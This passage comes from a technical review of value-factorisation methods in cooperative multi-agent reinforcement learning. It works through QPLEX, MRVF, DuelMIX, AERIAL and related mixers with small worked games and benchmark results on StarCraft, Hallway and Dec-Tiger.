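Qatten's weights come from multi-head attention, a network component that scales each input by its computed relevance. The weights can depend on the true state or the joint history, so an agent can count for more in some situations than in others. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes Qatten as VDN with global information added.

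However, the weights do not depend on the actions, so once the joint history is fixed, $Q_{tot}$ is a sum of per-agent terms. The penalty game has only one joint history, so Qatten's best fit there is the same as VDN's. In the two-step game from the QMIX paper, Qatten would choose the wrong table, as VDN did. For a single decision, Qatten is less expressive than QMIX, whose mixer can be nonlinear. Qatten's extra computation is modest because the attention module is needed only in training.

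### QPLEX: value and advantage

QPLEX is the only one of these four methods that builds the whole IGM class into its architecture. It splits each utility into two parts. The value, $V_i(h_i)$, is the highest utility that any of the agent's actions has after history $h_i$, and the advantage, $A_i(h_i,a_i)$, is the utility of action $a_i$ minus that value. The advantage is zero for the agent's preferred action and negative for the rest. A first module rescales both parts using the joint history, with positive factors that leave the agent's ranking unchanged. The mixer then computes

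$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,A_i(\mathbf{h},a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) > 0$$

The second sum is zero when every agent takes its preferred action and negative for any other joint action, so IGM holds exactly. Because the weights $\lambda_i$ depend on the whole joint action, the mixer can lower the value of each of the other joint actions by any amount. Setting every negative advantage to −1 and choosing weights that add up to the drop from the maximum reproduces any joint value that satisfies IGM and has a single best joint action.

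In the penalty game, the values add up to 8. The weight on an agent that picks B is 20 if its teammate picks A, which gives $8 - 20 = -12$. If neither agent picks A, both weights are 4, which gives $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$. The fit is exact, and the next table compares it with the others, using $\alpha = 0.1$ for Weighted QMIX and one of many possible solutions for QTRAN.

| | Both pick A | One picks A | Neither picks A |
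|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 8 | −12 | 0 |
| QTRAN's ceiling | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted QMIX, central | 8 | −6 | −6 |
| Weighted QMIX, optimistic | 8 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Qatten | −6.2 | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| QPLEX | 8 | −12 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues report that QPLEX learned the optimal policy in their small test games, including a harder version of this one in which (B, B) and (C, C) pay 6. The price is an attention network that must learn a weight for every agent and every joint action. (The guarantee weakens if the weights use the true state instead of the joint history, which the next section explains.)

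An exact fit exists, but training may not reach it. Suppose both agents currently prefer B. While they do, IGM requires QPLEX's value for (B, B) to be at least its value for (A, A). Its best fit sets both to 4, halfway between 0 and 8, and matches the other seven entries exactly, for a squared error of 32. If agent 1 shifts towards A, it passes through a tie at which (A, B) must have the highest value in the table, although its reward is −12. The error there is at least 205, so even the most expressive of these mixers has a barrier, which comes from IGM rather than from monotonicity. QPLEX's failure on the eight-predator hunting game is consistent with this.

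### Dropping the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, went further and removed the monotonicity constraint from QMIX's mixer. Its weights can then have either sign, so $Q_{tot}$ can fall when an agent's utility rises. The architecture no longer guarantees that the actions the agents individually prefer will together maximise $Q_{tot}$. Hu and colleagues argue that training leads to this agreement anyway, provided the agents mostly follow their current preferences instead of exploring uniformly.

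Their analysis covers a game with a single state, known payoffs $y(\mathbf{a})$ and one best joint action. It treats training as a continuous descent on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{q}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{q})\,\big(y(\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{q})\big)^2$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ lists all the agents' utilities and $\mu$ is the probability of each joint action. Each agent picks actions with a softmax rule, which favours higher utilities more strongly as a temperature $\tau$ falls. There are three assumptions:

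- At every point where the mixer fits the payoffs exactly, each agent has a single preferred action.
- The mixer responds to changes in the utilities that would spoil the exact fit (formally, its Jacobian has full rank in those directions).
- The temperature is low enough that preferred actions dominate the data.

Hu and colleagues note that under uniform exploration, an unconstrained mixer can fit the payoffs perfectly while the agents prefer the wrong actions. Their second theorem states that exact fits that satisfy IGM are stable when exploration is nearly greedy. Their third states that exact fits that violate IGM are saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some direction and training escapes. For a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that moves one agent towards its part of the best joint action $\mathbf{a}^*$, they give the curvature as roughly $-\tfrac{2}{\tau}[y(\mathbf{a}^*) - y(\bar{\mathbf{a}})]$,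 which is negative.

The third theorem cannot be right. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative, and at an exact fit it is zero. A point with the lowest possible loss has no direction in which the loss curves downwards. Working out the second derivative there gives

$$\mathbf{v}^{\top} H\,\mathbf{v} = 2\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{q})\,\big(\nabla Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a};\mathbf{q})^{\top}\mathbf{v}\big)^2 \ge 0$$

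Every term that involves a change in the agents' behaviour vanishes, because it is multiplied by an error and every error is zero. The proof also assumes that moving one agent towards the best joint action always improves the payoff. The penalty game violates this assumption, because the team's payoff falls from 0 to −12 when one agent switches from B to A while the other stays at B.

A concrete case makes the problem visible. Give both agents a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B and C, and let the mixer be

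$$Q_{tot} = 8 - 20\,(Q_1 + Q_2) + 32\,Q_1 Q_2$$

This yields 8, −12 and 0 in the right places. The team never chooses A except by accident, and earns 0. Yet $Q_{tot}$ is correct everywhere, so no amount of further data will produce a gradient. (B and C are tied here, but a slightly more complicated mixer could separate them.)

The experimental results were stronger than the theory. Hu and colleagues tested their method with nearly greedy exploration on two matrix games. The first is the penalty game with 12 in place of 8, and the second pays 12 for (A, A), 10 whenever at least one agent picks C, and 0 otherwise. Their method reproduced both payoff tables, and its agents ranked A first. QMIX settled on actions worth 0 in the first game and 10 in the second. QTRAN also reproduced both tables. Hu and colleagues count QPLEX as a failure because many of its estimates were far off, such as −44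 for a payoff of 0, but its agents also ranked A first in both games. Since an exact fit that violates IGM is not unstable, the unconstrained mixer's success must come from the path training took before reaching an exact fit.

On three StarCraft maps and three football tasks, with five runs each, their full method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. It differs from QMIX in more than the mixer, however. Without IGM, the agents' separate maxima no longer give the highest joint value, so the usual training target is unreliable. Hu and colleagues replace it with a SARSA-style target, which uses the joint action that the team actually took next:

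$$y = r + \gamma\,Q_{tot}(s',\mathbf{a}'_{\text{taken}})$$

They average such targets over several time horizons. They also add a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar states, measuring unfamiliarity by one network's error in predicting the output of another, fixed network.

Their ablations suggest that these additions matter a great deal. Removing the constraint from QMIX without them gave very poor results on maps such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and Hu and colleagues conclude that monotonicity helps in most cases. Exploring for 500,000 steps instead of 50,000 did not help. The new targets and the curiosity reward did not consistently improve standard QMIX either, so the gain seems to require both these additions and the removal of the constraint. On two other maps, the full method learned slightly more slowly than QMIX and reached about the same final performance.

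### Several rounds of choosing

Tao and colleagues study which joint actions training can converge to, whichever mixer a team uses. They note that a factorisation loss depends on the team's current choice $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ in ways that gradient descent does not account for. The choice determines which data the team collects, which joint actions Weighted QMIX gives full weight, and which actions have zero advantage in QPLEX. The paper therefore treats learning as a sequence of steps, each of which fixes the current choice, minimises the loss, and finds the joint action the agents now prefer. A joint action is a *stable point* if a step that starts from it can return it. It is strongly stable if every minimum of the loss returns it, and weakly stable if only some do.

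A method is sure to end at the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other is stable. Tao and colleagues find that none of three well-known methods meets this standard:

- In Weighted QMIX, the best joint action is sometimes not stable at all.
- QPLEX can have several stable points that are not optimal. In the penalty game, (B, B) meets their conditions, with the error of 32 calculated above.
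- ResQ, a 2022 method, adds to a monotonic mixer a correction that can only lower values and does not apply to the team's current choice. Its only stable points are optimal, but they are weakly stable, so a team can find the best joint action and then lose it.

Their own method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), lets the agents choose several times before they act. In the first round, a monotonic mixer fits the estimated joint values $\hat{Q}$ as usual. In round $k$, it fits only the improvement over the previous round's choice:

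$$\max\big\{\hat{Q}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}(\mathbf{h},\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{\,k-1}),\ 0\big\}$$

Suppose the first round of the penalty game ends at (B, B), which is worth 0. The targets for the second round are 8 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else, because the method clips the −12s to 0. A monotonic mixer can fit this table exactly, so the agents switch to (A, A). In the third round all targets are 0 because no joint action is better than (A, A), and the procedure stops. Tao and colleagues prove that joint actions with the lowest target are never stable points, provided that exploration is rare enough, the team explores by picking whole joint actions at random, and the mixer finds its best fit. Each round therefore improves on the last until the team reaches the best joint action.

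The agents need one another's choices during execution, because in every round each agent's network takes the previous round's joint action as an input. To decide when to stop, the method also compares values from $\hat{Q}$, a central network that uses all the agents' histories and, on most of the StarCraft maps, the true state. In the penalty game, the agents don't need to communicate, because they have no private information and each could work out every round alone. Under partial observability they cannot do this, because a teammate's choice depends on a history they have not seen. Tao and colleagues write that the method can be interpreted as several rounds of communication.

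MRVF can therefore exceed the decentralised optimum. In Sensor, sensor 3 could choose to scan in the first round if it sees target 2, and sensor 1 could read that choice and switch off in the second. The team would then earn 15 per step instead of 12.5. Tao and colleagues attribute MRVF's slight advantage over a single round on StarCraft to agents learning their teammates' intentions in this way.

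With that reservation, the test results depended heavily on payoffs. In the hunting game with eight predators, every method did well when a lone capture carried no penalty. At penalties of 2 and 5, predators trained with most methods other than MRVF avoided captures and scored about zero. Weighted QMIX worked only at moderate penalties, while MRVF did best even at 5. As the penalty grew, the share of MRVF's actions chosen in the second round rose from 30% to nearly 50%. On StarCraft, that share was typically about 20%. The third round supplied about 5% of actions in both games. Computation grows with the number of rounds because MRVF evaluates the mixer and the central network in each one.

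On StarCraft, the more expressive single-round mixers had little to show for their flexibility. Tao and colleagues counted the maps on which each of seven methods came first or last, allowing for ties:

| Method | Maps on which it was best | Maps on which it was worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

(The seventh, NA²Q, is also monotonic. It was best on four maps and never worst.) They explain that StarCraft payoffs are nearly monotonic. On the map 3s_vs_5z, damage to enemies accounts for 750 of the 1,000 points a team can earn, and a single action by one agent changes the total only slightly.

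### Thirteen algorithms in Hallway

Hallway is a better test of whether expressiveness is the problem, because QMIX fails there and the agents could win every game without messages. In work that first appeared in August 2025, Wojtala and colleagues ran thirteen algorithms on the version with three agents and corridors of 2, 6 and 10 cells. Eleven use value factorisation: VDN, QMIX, both forms of Weighted QMIX, QPLEX, Qatten, QTRAN, NA²Q, DVD, SHAQ and CDS. The other two, MAPPO and COMA, are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agents' action probabilities directly and have no mixer.

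Each algorithm ran for 2 million steps on each of five random seeds, with 32 test games every 10,000 steps. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. None of the thirteen algorithms solved the task. QMIX won 9.7% of its games at the end of training, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across seeds. Wojtala and colleagues report the other twelve algorithms' results only as learning curves.

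This is strong evidence that a richer mixer would not be enough. QPLEX can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, and QTRAN and Weighted QMIX were designed specifically for payoffs on which a monotonic mixer fails. All three failed too. MAPPO and COMA also failed, which suggests that the main obstacle is not specific to factorisation. Methods that use a monotonic mixer can also succeed. MASIA, whose agents exchange messages, used QMIX's mixer and won 100% of its games. Wojtala and colleagues' method, which shares information only in training, used the same mixer.

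Even a complete IGM mixer does not fit Hallway exactly. In the original two-agent version, suppose both agents follow the timetable and start on cell 1. Going to the goal at once would earn a reward of 10, while waiting for step 4 is worth 9.70 after discounting, so the accurate joint values are highest when both go. If B had started on cell 4 instead, A would lose the game by going. A's history is the same in both cases, so no utilities can match the best joint action in both. The accurate values for a team that wins every game therefore lie outside the IGM class. The misfit is only 3% of the reward, though, so it is unlikely to explain win rates near 10%.

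The test doesn't rule out several other explanations, one of which is that the agents see too few wins to learn from. If each agent chooses randomly between moving left, moving right and staying still, a game lasts about five steps on average, because the agent in the shortest corridor soon reaches the goal and ends it. All three arrive together, and so win, in about one game in 1,700. Even if the agents had behaved randomly for all 50,000 steps of the exploration period, they would have played some 9,000 games and won about five. A replay buffer of 5,000 games would hold about three of those wins.

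Sparse rewards cannot fully explain the failure, since MASIA learned the task with the same exploration schedule. But agents that exchange messages can learn more from each win. They can learn that they won because they were equally close to the goal, and repeat this from other starting cells by waiting for one another. Agents without messages can learn only that going at a certain moment worked this time and usually does not. However, MAIC, which also uses communication, won no games.

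It is also unclear how much tuning affected the results. Wojtala and colleagues ran all the algorithms with the same learning rate, batch size, buffer size and exploration schedule, which they also used on their simpler StarCraft maps. They tried several settings for their own method on Hallway, and the schedule they had chosen for StarCraft solved the task in four of five runs. They report no such search for the other thirteen algorithms, so some of those might have won more often with a longer exploration period or a different learning rate.

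## Giving the mixing network the true state

Most proofs about value factorisation concern joint histories, but most of the code gives the mixer the true state. Rashid and colleagues require the agents' separate choices to maximise $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})$, but they train $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a},s)$, because QMIX's hypernetworks take the state as input. QPLEX has the same mismatch, since its proofs use weights that depend on the joint history and its code computes them from the state. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point to mixers that take the state as input in three common software libraries, PyMARL, PyMARL2 and JaxMARL. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a hypernetwork that takes the global state, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement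 Learning* (2026) teaches QMIX in this form.

The state is a convenient input because a simulator can supply it exactly and it is usually much shorter than the joint history. But it can contain facts that no agent knows.

### When the best action for the state is the wrong one

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with Dec-Tiger. In the paper's version, an episode ends as soon as an agent opens a door. The team loses 1 for each agent that listens. It earns 20 if both agents open the treasure door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. If only one agent opens a door, the team earns 9 for the treasure door or loses 101 for the tiger's.

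Suppose one step remains and the tiger is on the right. Each agent has listened once. Agent 1 heard the tiger on the left and agent 2 heard it on the right, so their observations together favour neither side.

| Joint action | Value given the true state | Value given both sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | 20 | −15 |
| Both open right | −50 | −15 |

Given the state, both agents should open the left door. Given what they have heard, they should listen.

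Averaging over the possible states corrects the values in this case, but the average still uses both sounds, and each agent has heard only one. If both had heard the tiger on the left, a team that pooled its sounds would be 97% sure the tiger was there and would open the right-hand door, but agent 1 alone cannot tell this case from the one in the table. The best expected reward for this last step is 20 for a team that sees the state, about 12.8 for one that pools its sounds, and −2 for agents acting separately, who should always listen. Phan and colleagues warn that replacing the state with the joint history would still assume a central controller. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that a belief about the state alone is not enough, because an agent in a team must also predict its teammates' actions, which depend on histories it has never seen.

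### Why the state cannot change QMIX's choices

Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2025), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the existing guarantees survive the switch from histories to states. They restated IGM for a joint value that depends on both. Their condition, history-state IGM, averages over the states that are possible given the joint history:

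$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_{s\mid\mathbf{h}}\big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\big] = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\Big)$$

QMIX satisfies a stronger condition, because monotonicity guarantees IGM in every state. The agents' preferred joint action has the highest $Q_{tot}$ in each state, so it also has the highest weighted average over states for any weighting, including the one in the definition. The same is true of QPLEX, because its positive weights preserve the agents' preferences in every state.

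Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state adds no bias to QMIX or QPLEX. What they prove is narrower: the agents' choices always agree with the averaged joint value. They acknowledge that the state still influences the values being learned, and this can change which action the agents end up preferring. One agent and one decision are enough to show how. Suppose the agent cannot tell two states apart, and tries both actions equally often:

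| | State 1 (80% of the time) | State 2 (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

The agent should choose A. A mixer without the state would fit the two averages exactly and rank A first. A state-fed monotonic mixer is trained to fit all four payoffs, but it must use the same ranking in both states. If it ranks A first, its best fit in state 2 values both actions at 5, which gives a weighted squared error of $0.2 \times 50 = 10$. If it ranks B first, its best fit in state 1 values both actions at 1.5, which gives an error of $0.8 \times 4.5 = 3.6$. The best overall fit therefore ranks B first, and the agent chooses B. The mixer's averaged values are 1.2 for A and 3.2 for B, so history-state IGM holds even though the agent chooses the wrong action.

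Training need not end there. To change its ranking, the agent must pass through a tie, where the error is 13.6, so gradient descent that starts with A ranked first can keep that ranking. But the example shows that giving the mixer the state can cause an error that a mixer without the state would not make.

### Weighted QMIX and QPLEX

Marchesini and colleagues could not extend their proof for QMIX to Weighted QMIX. The original theory for Weighted QMIX assumes that every agent sees the full state, and the researchers know of no version without that assumption. Their proof for QMIX relies on the best joint action being the same in every state, but the unrestricted estimate that sets Weighted QMIX's weights can be highest for different joint actions in different states.

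In Dec-Tiger, after the conflicting sounds, central weighting would give "both open left" full weight when the tiger is on the right and weight $\alpha$ when it is on the left. If $Q_{tot}$ did not itself take the state, its value for this joint action would be $(20-50\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ instead of −15. With $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 13.6, so opening a door at random would look much better than listening. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the setting Phan and colleagues used in their tests, it is −10, and listening would still look better.

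QPLEX with state input keeps IGM but can no longer represent every joint value that satisfies it. Marchesini and colleagues argue that this would require feeding the joint history into the mixer. A small example proves this limitation. Suppose there is only one state, and each of two agents has privately seen its own coin toss. Action 1 is always best for both. If both take action 2, the team loses 1 if the tosses matched and 10 if they did not. The penalty could differ in this way if the agents' later actions depend on what they saw.

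With the state and joint action fixed, QPLEX's weights are fixed too, so the loss it predicts has the form $u_1(h_1) + u_2(h_2)$. The losses must sum to 2 over the two cases with matching tosses and to 20 over the two mismatched cases. No utilities can satisfy both, because each sum equals $u_1(H)+u_2(H)+u_1(T)+u_2(T)$. Weights that depend on the joint history avoid the problem because they can differ between matched and mismatched tosses.

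Baisero and colleagues met the same limit in QFIX, their simpler alternative to QPLEX. QFIX multiplies the joint advantage from a method such as VDN by a single positive weight and adds a bias. If the weight and bias take both the joint history and the state as inputs, QFIX can represent every IGM value after averaging over states. The proof lets the weight and bias ignore the state. Baisero and colleagues could not prove the same result when the state is the only input, and the coin example shows that it is false for the versions that add up the agents' advantages.

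They nevertheless used state-only weights in their StarCraft tests, to match the available QPLEX code. Their additive version performed at least slightly better than QPLEX overall with a much smaller mixer, which had about 20,000 parameters instead of 135,000 on one set of five-agent tasks. Neither mixer was fully expressive in this form, so full expressiveness cannot explain the result.

### DuelMIX

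Marchesini and colleagues designed DuelMIX to restore full expressiveness. QPLEX computes an agent's value as the maximum of its utilities, whereas DuelMIX gives each agent's network separate outputs for a value $V_i(h_i)$ and an advantage $A_i(h_i,a_i)$. It then subtracts the highest advantage from each advantage, so that the preferred action gets zero. This "dueling" design comes from single-agent learning, where every update trains the value output whichever action the agent took.

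A first module rescales both outputs using the state. The mixer then computes

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i w'_i(\mathbf{h},s)\,V_i(h_i,s) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a})\,A_i(h_i,s,a_i), \qquad \lambda_i > 0$$

The weights $w'_i$ can have any sign because the first sum does not affect the choice of action. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marchesini and colleagues gave the joint history to $w'_i$ but not to $\lambda_i$, and claimed that this design was also fully expressive. The coin example contradicts that claim, because the predicted loss would still be a sum of separate terms. The 2025 version gives the joint history to both.

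One test of DuelMIX used Box Pushing on a 30-by-30 grid. The team earns 100 for bringing the large box to the goal and 10 for a small one, and loses 10 if an agent hits a wall or pushes the large box alone. The episode ends when any box reaches the goal or after 100 steps. With VDN, QMIX, Qatten and QPLEX, the agents wandered for a few steps before one of them pushed a small box to the goal. DuelMIX's agents improved on this by going straight to the small boxes and delivering them at the same time, but this policy presumably earns at most 20 and leaves the large box, worth 100, undelivered.

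The other tests used SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft combat tasks. Returns range from 0 to 20, and a team that defeats the enemy gets 20. DuelMIX had the highest average return on most of the seven maps. It differs from QPLEX in both its agent networks and its mixer inputs, so these results do not show how much the joint history contributed.

### Replacing the state with noise or a constant

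If the state cannot affect the agents' choices directly, a mixer might work without it. Marchesini and colleagues replaced the state with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with a constant vector. They ran each version ten times on three SMACLite maps. Each cell below gives the average return with the state, random numbers and the constant vector, in that order.

| Method | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5s10z | 7sz |
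|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 16.0 / 12.4 / 11.4 | 15.8 / 9.2 / 8.0 | 16.7 / 12.7 / 12.0 |
| Qatten | 12.2 / 11.8 / 11.7 | 16.5 / 12.0 / 11.9 | 10.7 / 11.3 / 11.2 |
| QPLEX | 17.4 / 13.9 / 14.4 | 16.4 / 16.4 / 17.1 | 16.3 / 14.1 / 12.5 |
| DuelMIX | 18.6 / 17.2 / 17.0 | 19.0 / 19.3 / 19.2 | 19.1 / 17.5 / 17.9 |

The state gave the best result in nine of the twelve comparisons, and QMIX's results fell most without it. But the runs without the state used settings chosen for the versions with it, and on 5s10z much of the state's apparent advantage came from this tuning. After a new search for settings on that map, QMIX with a constant in place of the state rose from 8.0 to 14.7, close to its 15.8 with the state. QPLEX reached 18.3 with a constant and 18.0 with random numbers, against 16.2 with the state, although the last figure had an uncertainty of 2.1.

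Marchesini and colleagues suggest that noise in the weights may encourage exploration, but this cannot explain why the constant vector did about as well after tuning. Their results also qualify the conclusion Rashid and colleagues had reached by 2020, that state information is necessary for consistent performance across StarCraft maps. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues had compared QMIX with a version whose mixing weights did not depend on the state.

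DuelMIX lost little without the state, which may be because its mixer still had the joint history.

### Attention over the agents' memories

Phan and colleagues' method, AERIAL, replaces the true state with the internal vectors $m_1,\dots,m_n$ of the agents' recurrent networks. These vectors summarise the local histories the agents act on, including any misleading observations, which the true state leaves out.

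AERIAL stacks these memories into a matrix $M$ and passes it through four attention heads. Head $c$ computes

$$\mathrm{att}_c(M) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_q^c(M)\,W_k^c(M)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) W_v^c(M)$$

Here $W_q^c$, $W_k^c$ and $W_v^c$ are small networks that each output a vector of size $d = 64$ for every agent. The softmax turns the similarity between two agents' vectors into a weight, so each agent's row in the result is a weighted average of information from the whole team. AERIAL adds up the four heads' outputs, passes the sum through three more layers, and feeds the result to QMIX's hypernetworks in place of the state. Gradients do not flow back into the memories through this path, so only training the utilities shapes them. The rest of QMIX is unchanged.

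Phan and colleagues use attention because the agents' histories are correlated. In Dec-Tiger, each agent hears the tiger on the left half the time. If what they heard were independent, agent 1 would hear left while agent 2 heard right 25% of the time, but the actual figure is 12.75%. A large enough hypernetwork could in principle learn such dependencies from the memories alone, so some of the benefit of attention may come from the extra layers.

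In four-step Dec-Tiger, averaged over 50 runs, AERIAL earned about 0. Without attention, it earned about −8, mostly because the agents listened at every step. The methods that give the mixing network the true state, including QMIX, QPLEX and both forms of Weighted QMIX, earned about −15. Their agents opened the same door at the first step without listening, and did worse than agents that never open a door.

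Phan and colleagues compare these returns with an optimum of 4.8, but that optimum is for the version in which the tiger's position resets after a door opens. When opening a door ends the episode instead, agents can earn about 5.06 by listening twice, opening a door if the two sounds match, and otherwise listening to the end. AERIAL therefore still fell well short of the decentralised optimum.

On the original StarCraft maps, AERIAL did about as well as QMIX or better after 2 million training steps:

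| Map | Games won by AERIAL | Games won by QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 95% | 95% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 97% | 90% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 52% | 59% |
| 3s_vs_5z | 96% | 81% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 77% | 67% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 18% | 2% |

Phan and colleagues do not claim a significant improvement here. These maps have deterministic observations and similar starting positions, so the state leaves out little that matters. They built MessySMAC, which uses the same maps but adds randomness to both. It flips the sign of an observation's measured values with a set probability, 15% in the main tests. It also makes the agents take ten random steps, during which the enemy can already attack, before each episode officially begins.

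AERIAL won the most games on all six MessySMAC maps. The version without attention came second on five of them, and these two were the only methods to make notable progress on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Every method did worse as Phan and colleagues increased the noise or the number of random steps, but AERIAL kept the highest average win rate throughout.

A third version, which received the agents' raw joint history, did worst on every MessySMAC map and earned about −15 in Dec-Tiger. This result is weak evidence against using joint histories, because the version's mixer also received the true state. A version with the raw history alone would have been a more direct test.

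Giving the mixer the agents' memories instead of the true state does not remove every problem the state causes. In the example with actions A and B, AERIAL would fit the averages correctly if no agent could distinguish the two states. But if a teammate could see which state it was, that teammate's memory would reveal it to the mixer, and the best fit could again rank B first.

### The same information at execution

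In MessySMAC, AERIAL's agents had the same information during play as QMIX's agents, so AERIAL's advantage came from better training. No input to the mixer can raise the decentralised optimum, so a Sensor team would still earn at most 12.5 per step even if the mixer's input included target 2. Hallway leaves much more room for better training to help, but the papers that introduced DuelMIX and AERIAL did not test them there.

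A later method, *GlobeDiff* (2026), tries to give agents an estimate of the global state while they act. It trains a generative model to infer the state from an agent's own recent observations or, when these reveal too little, from observations pooled across agents. An estimate based on an agent's own observations may make learning easier, but an agent with perfect memory could work out everything in it for itself. Pooled observations do add information, but they require agents to communicate.

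Even exact values do not guarantee that agents with limited views will learn to act well. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives an example in which an agent cannot see a hidden state that moves between L, M and R. If the agent chooses left and right equally often, it earns 2/3 per step, and the policy gradient is zero because the effects of its actions cancel out when averaged over the hidden states. Choosing one of them a quarter of the time would earn 10/13. The agent could earn almost as much without seeing the state as it could with full information, although the paper attributes the problem to partial observability. The figures imply a reward of 1 in L and R and none in M, so an agent that always chose right would soon reach R and stay there, earning 1 per step.

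## Random rewards, transitions and observations

Randomness can lower a team's reward in ways that need different remedies. One agent may be unable to see the result of a random event. In the Sensor task, for example, sensor 1 cannot see whether target 2 has appeared, and a message would help. Chance can also lower the reward after every agent has acted correctly, which reduces the best possible return even for a team that shares its observations. During training, a bad joint action can look good because it happened to earn high rewards in the episodes the team collected, so the team does worse than it could have with the information it had.

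### When moves can fail

Suppose that in Hallway each move fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and leaves the agent where it was. Both agents are waiting on the last cells of their corridors. If both try to enter the goal, the team wins with probability $(1-p)^2$. If both moves fail, which happens with probability $p^2$, they can try again. If only one succeeds, the team loses. The chance of winning is therefore

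$$W = (1-p)^2 + p^2 W, \qquad W = \frac{(1-p)^2}{1-p^2} = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

This is about 82% at $p = 0.1$ and 67% at $p = 0.2$. Messages cannot raise it, because an agent that is still on its last cell while the game continues already knows that its teammate has not entered the goal either, so both know when to try again. Sending one agent alone can only lose the game or, if its move fails, waste a step.

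The agents must also reach their last cells, and neither can see whether the other has been delayed. In the original task, with four cells per corridor, suppose both walk straight to the last cell and wait there until an agreed step. With $p = 0.1$, they win about 71% of games if they first try to enter at step 4, which is the best choice when moves never fail. If they wait until step 7, they win 81.8%, less than 0.1 percentage points below the limit. If each knew the other's position, they could first try at step 3.4 on average, but they would win almost no more games.

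A team that wins 71% of these games therefore loses 18 percentage points to bad luck and 11 to a convention that leaves too little time for delays. The win rate alone does not separate the two. *Coordination Matters* proposes recording the coordination process alongside the return. In its task-allocation environment, for example, it counts how often several agents select the same task before a fixed rule resolves the conflict. The paper found that policies with nearly identical returns can coordinate very differently. The equivalent in Hallway would be to record which moves the agents attempted. A loss would then count as bad luck if both agents tried to enter in the same step and one failed, and as miscoordination if only one tried.

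### Optimism and gambles

An optimistic learner tries to avoid relative overgeneralisation by discounting bad outcomes, assuming that a teammate caused them. In the extreme version, Lauer and Riedmiller's distributed Q-learning, an agent updates an action's value only when the new estimate is higher than the old one. According to *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018), distributed Q-learning finds optimal policies in deterministic cooperative games but may not in stochastic ones.

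Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise. With $\delta$ for the temporal-difference error, the agent uses two learning rates, $\alpha > \beta$:

$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ Q + \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As Amato notes, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning as $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, and distributed Q-learning as $\beta$ approaches 0 and $\alpha$ approaches 1.

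In the first of two example decisions, an agent plays the penalty game with a teammate that still picks at random. The reward is 8 if both agents pick A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. The agent should learn to prefer A. In the second decision, the teammate has no influence, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 4, so the agent should choose the certain reward.

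With small learning rates, an action's value settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. For the gamble, this means $0.4\,\alpha\,(10-Q) = 0.6\,\beta\,Q$. The table gives the values of $Q$ for different ratios of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

| $\beta/\alpha$ | Penalty game, A | Penalty game, B | Gamble (sure payoff: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | −5.3 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | −2.9 | −2.8 | 5.3 |
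| 0.5 | −2.0 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | −0.6 | 8.7 |
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The agent prefers A in the penalty game only if the ratio is below 4/7, and rejects the gamble only if it is above 2/3. No ratio leads the agent to choose correctly in both cases, and at 0.6 it chooses wrongly in both. An agent that sees only its own actions and the team's reward cannot tell whether a bad result came from its teammate or from chance.

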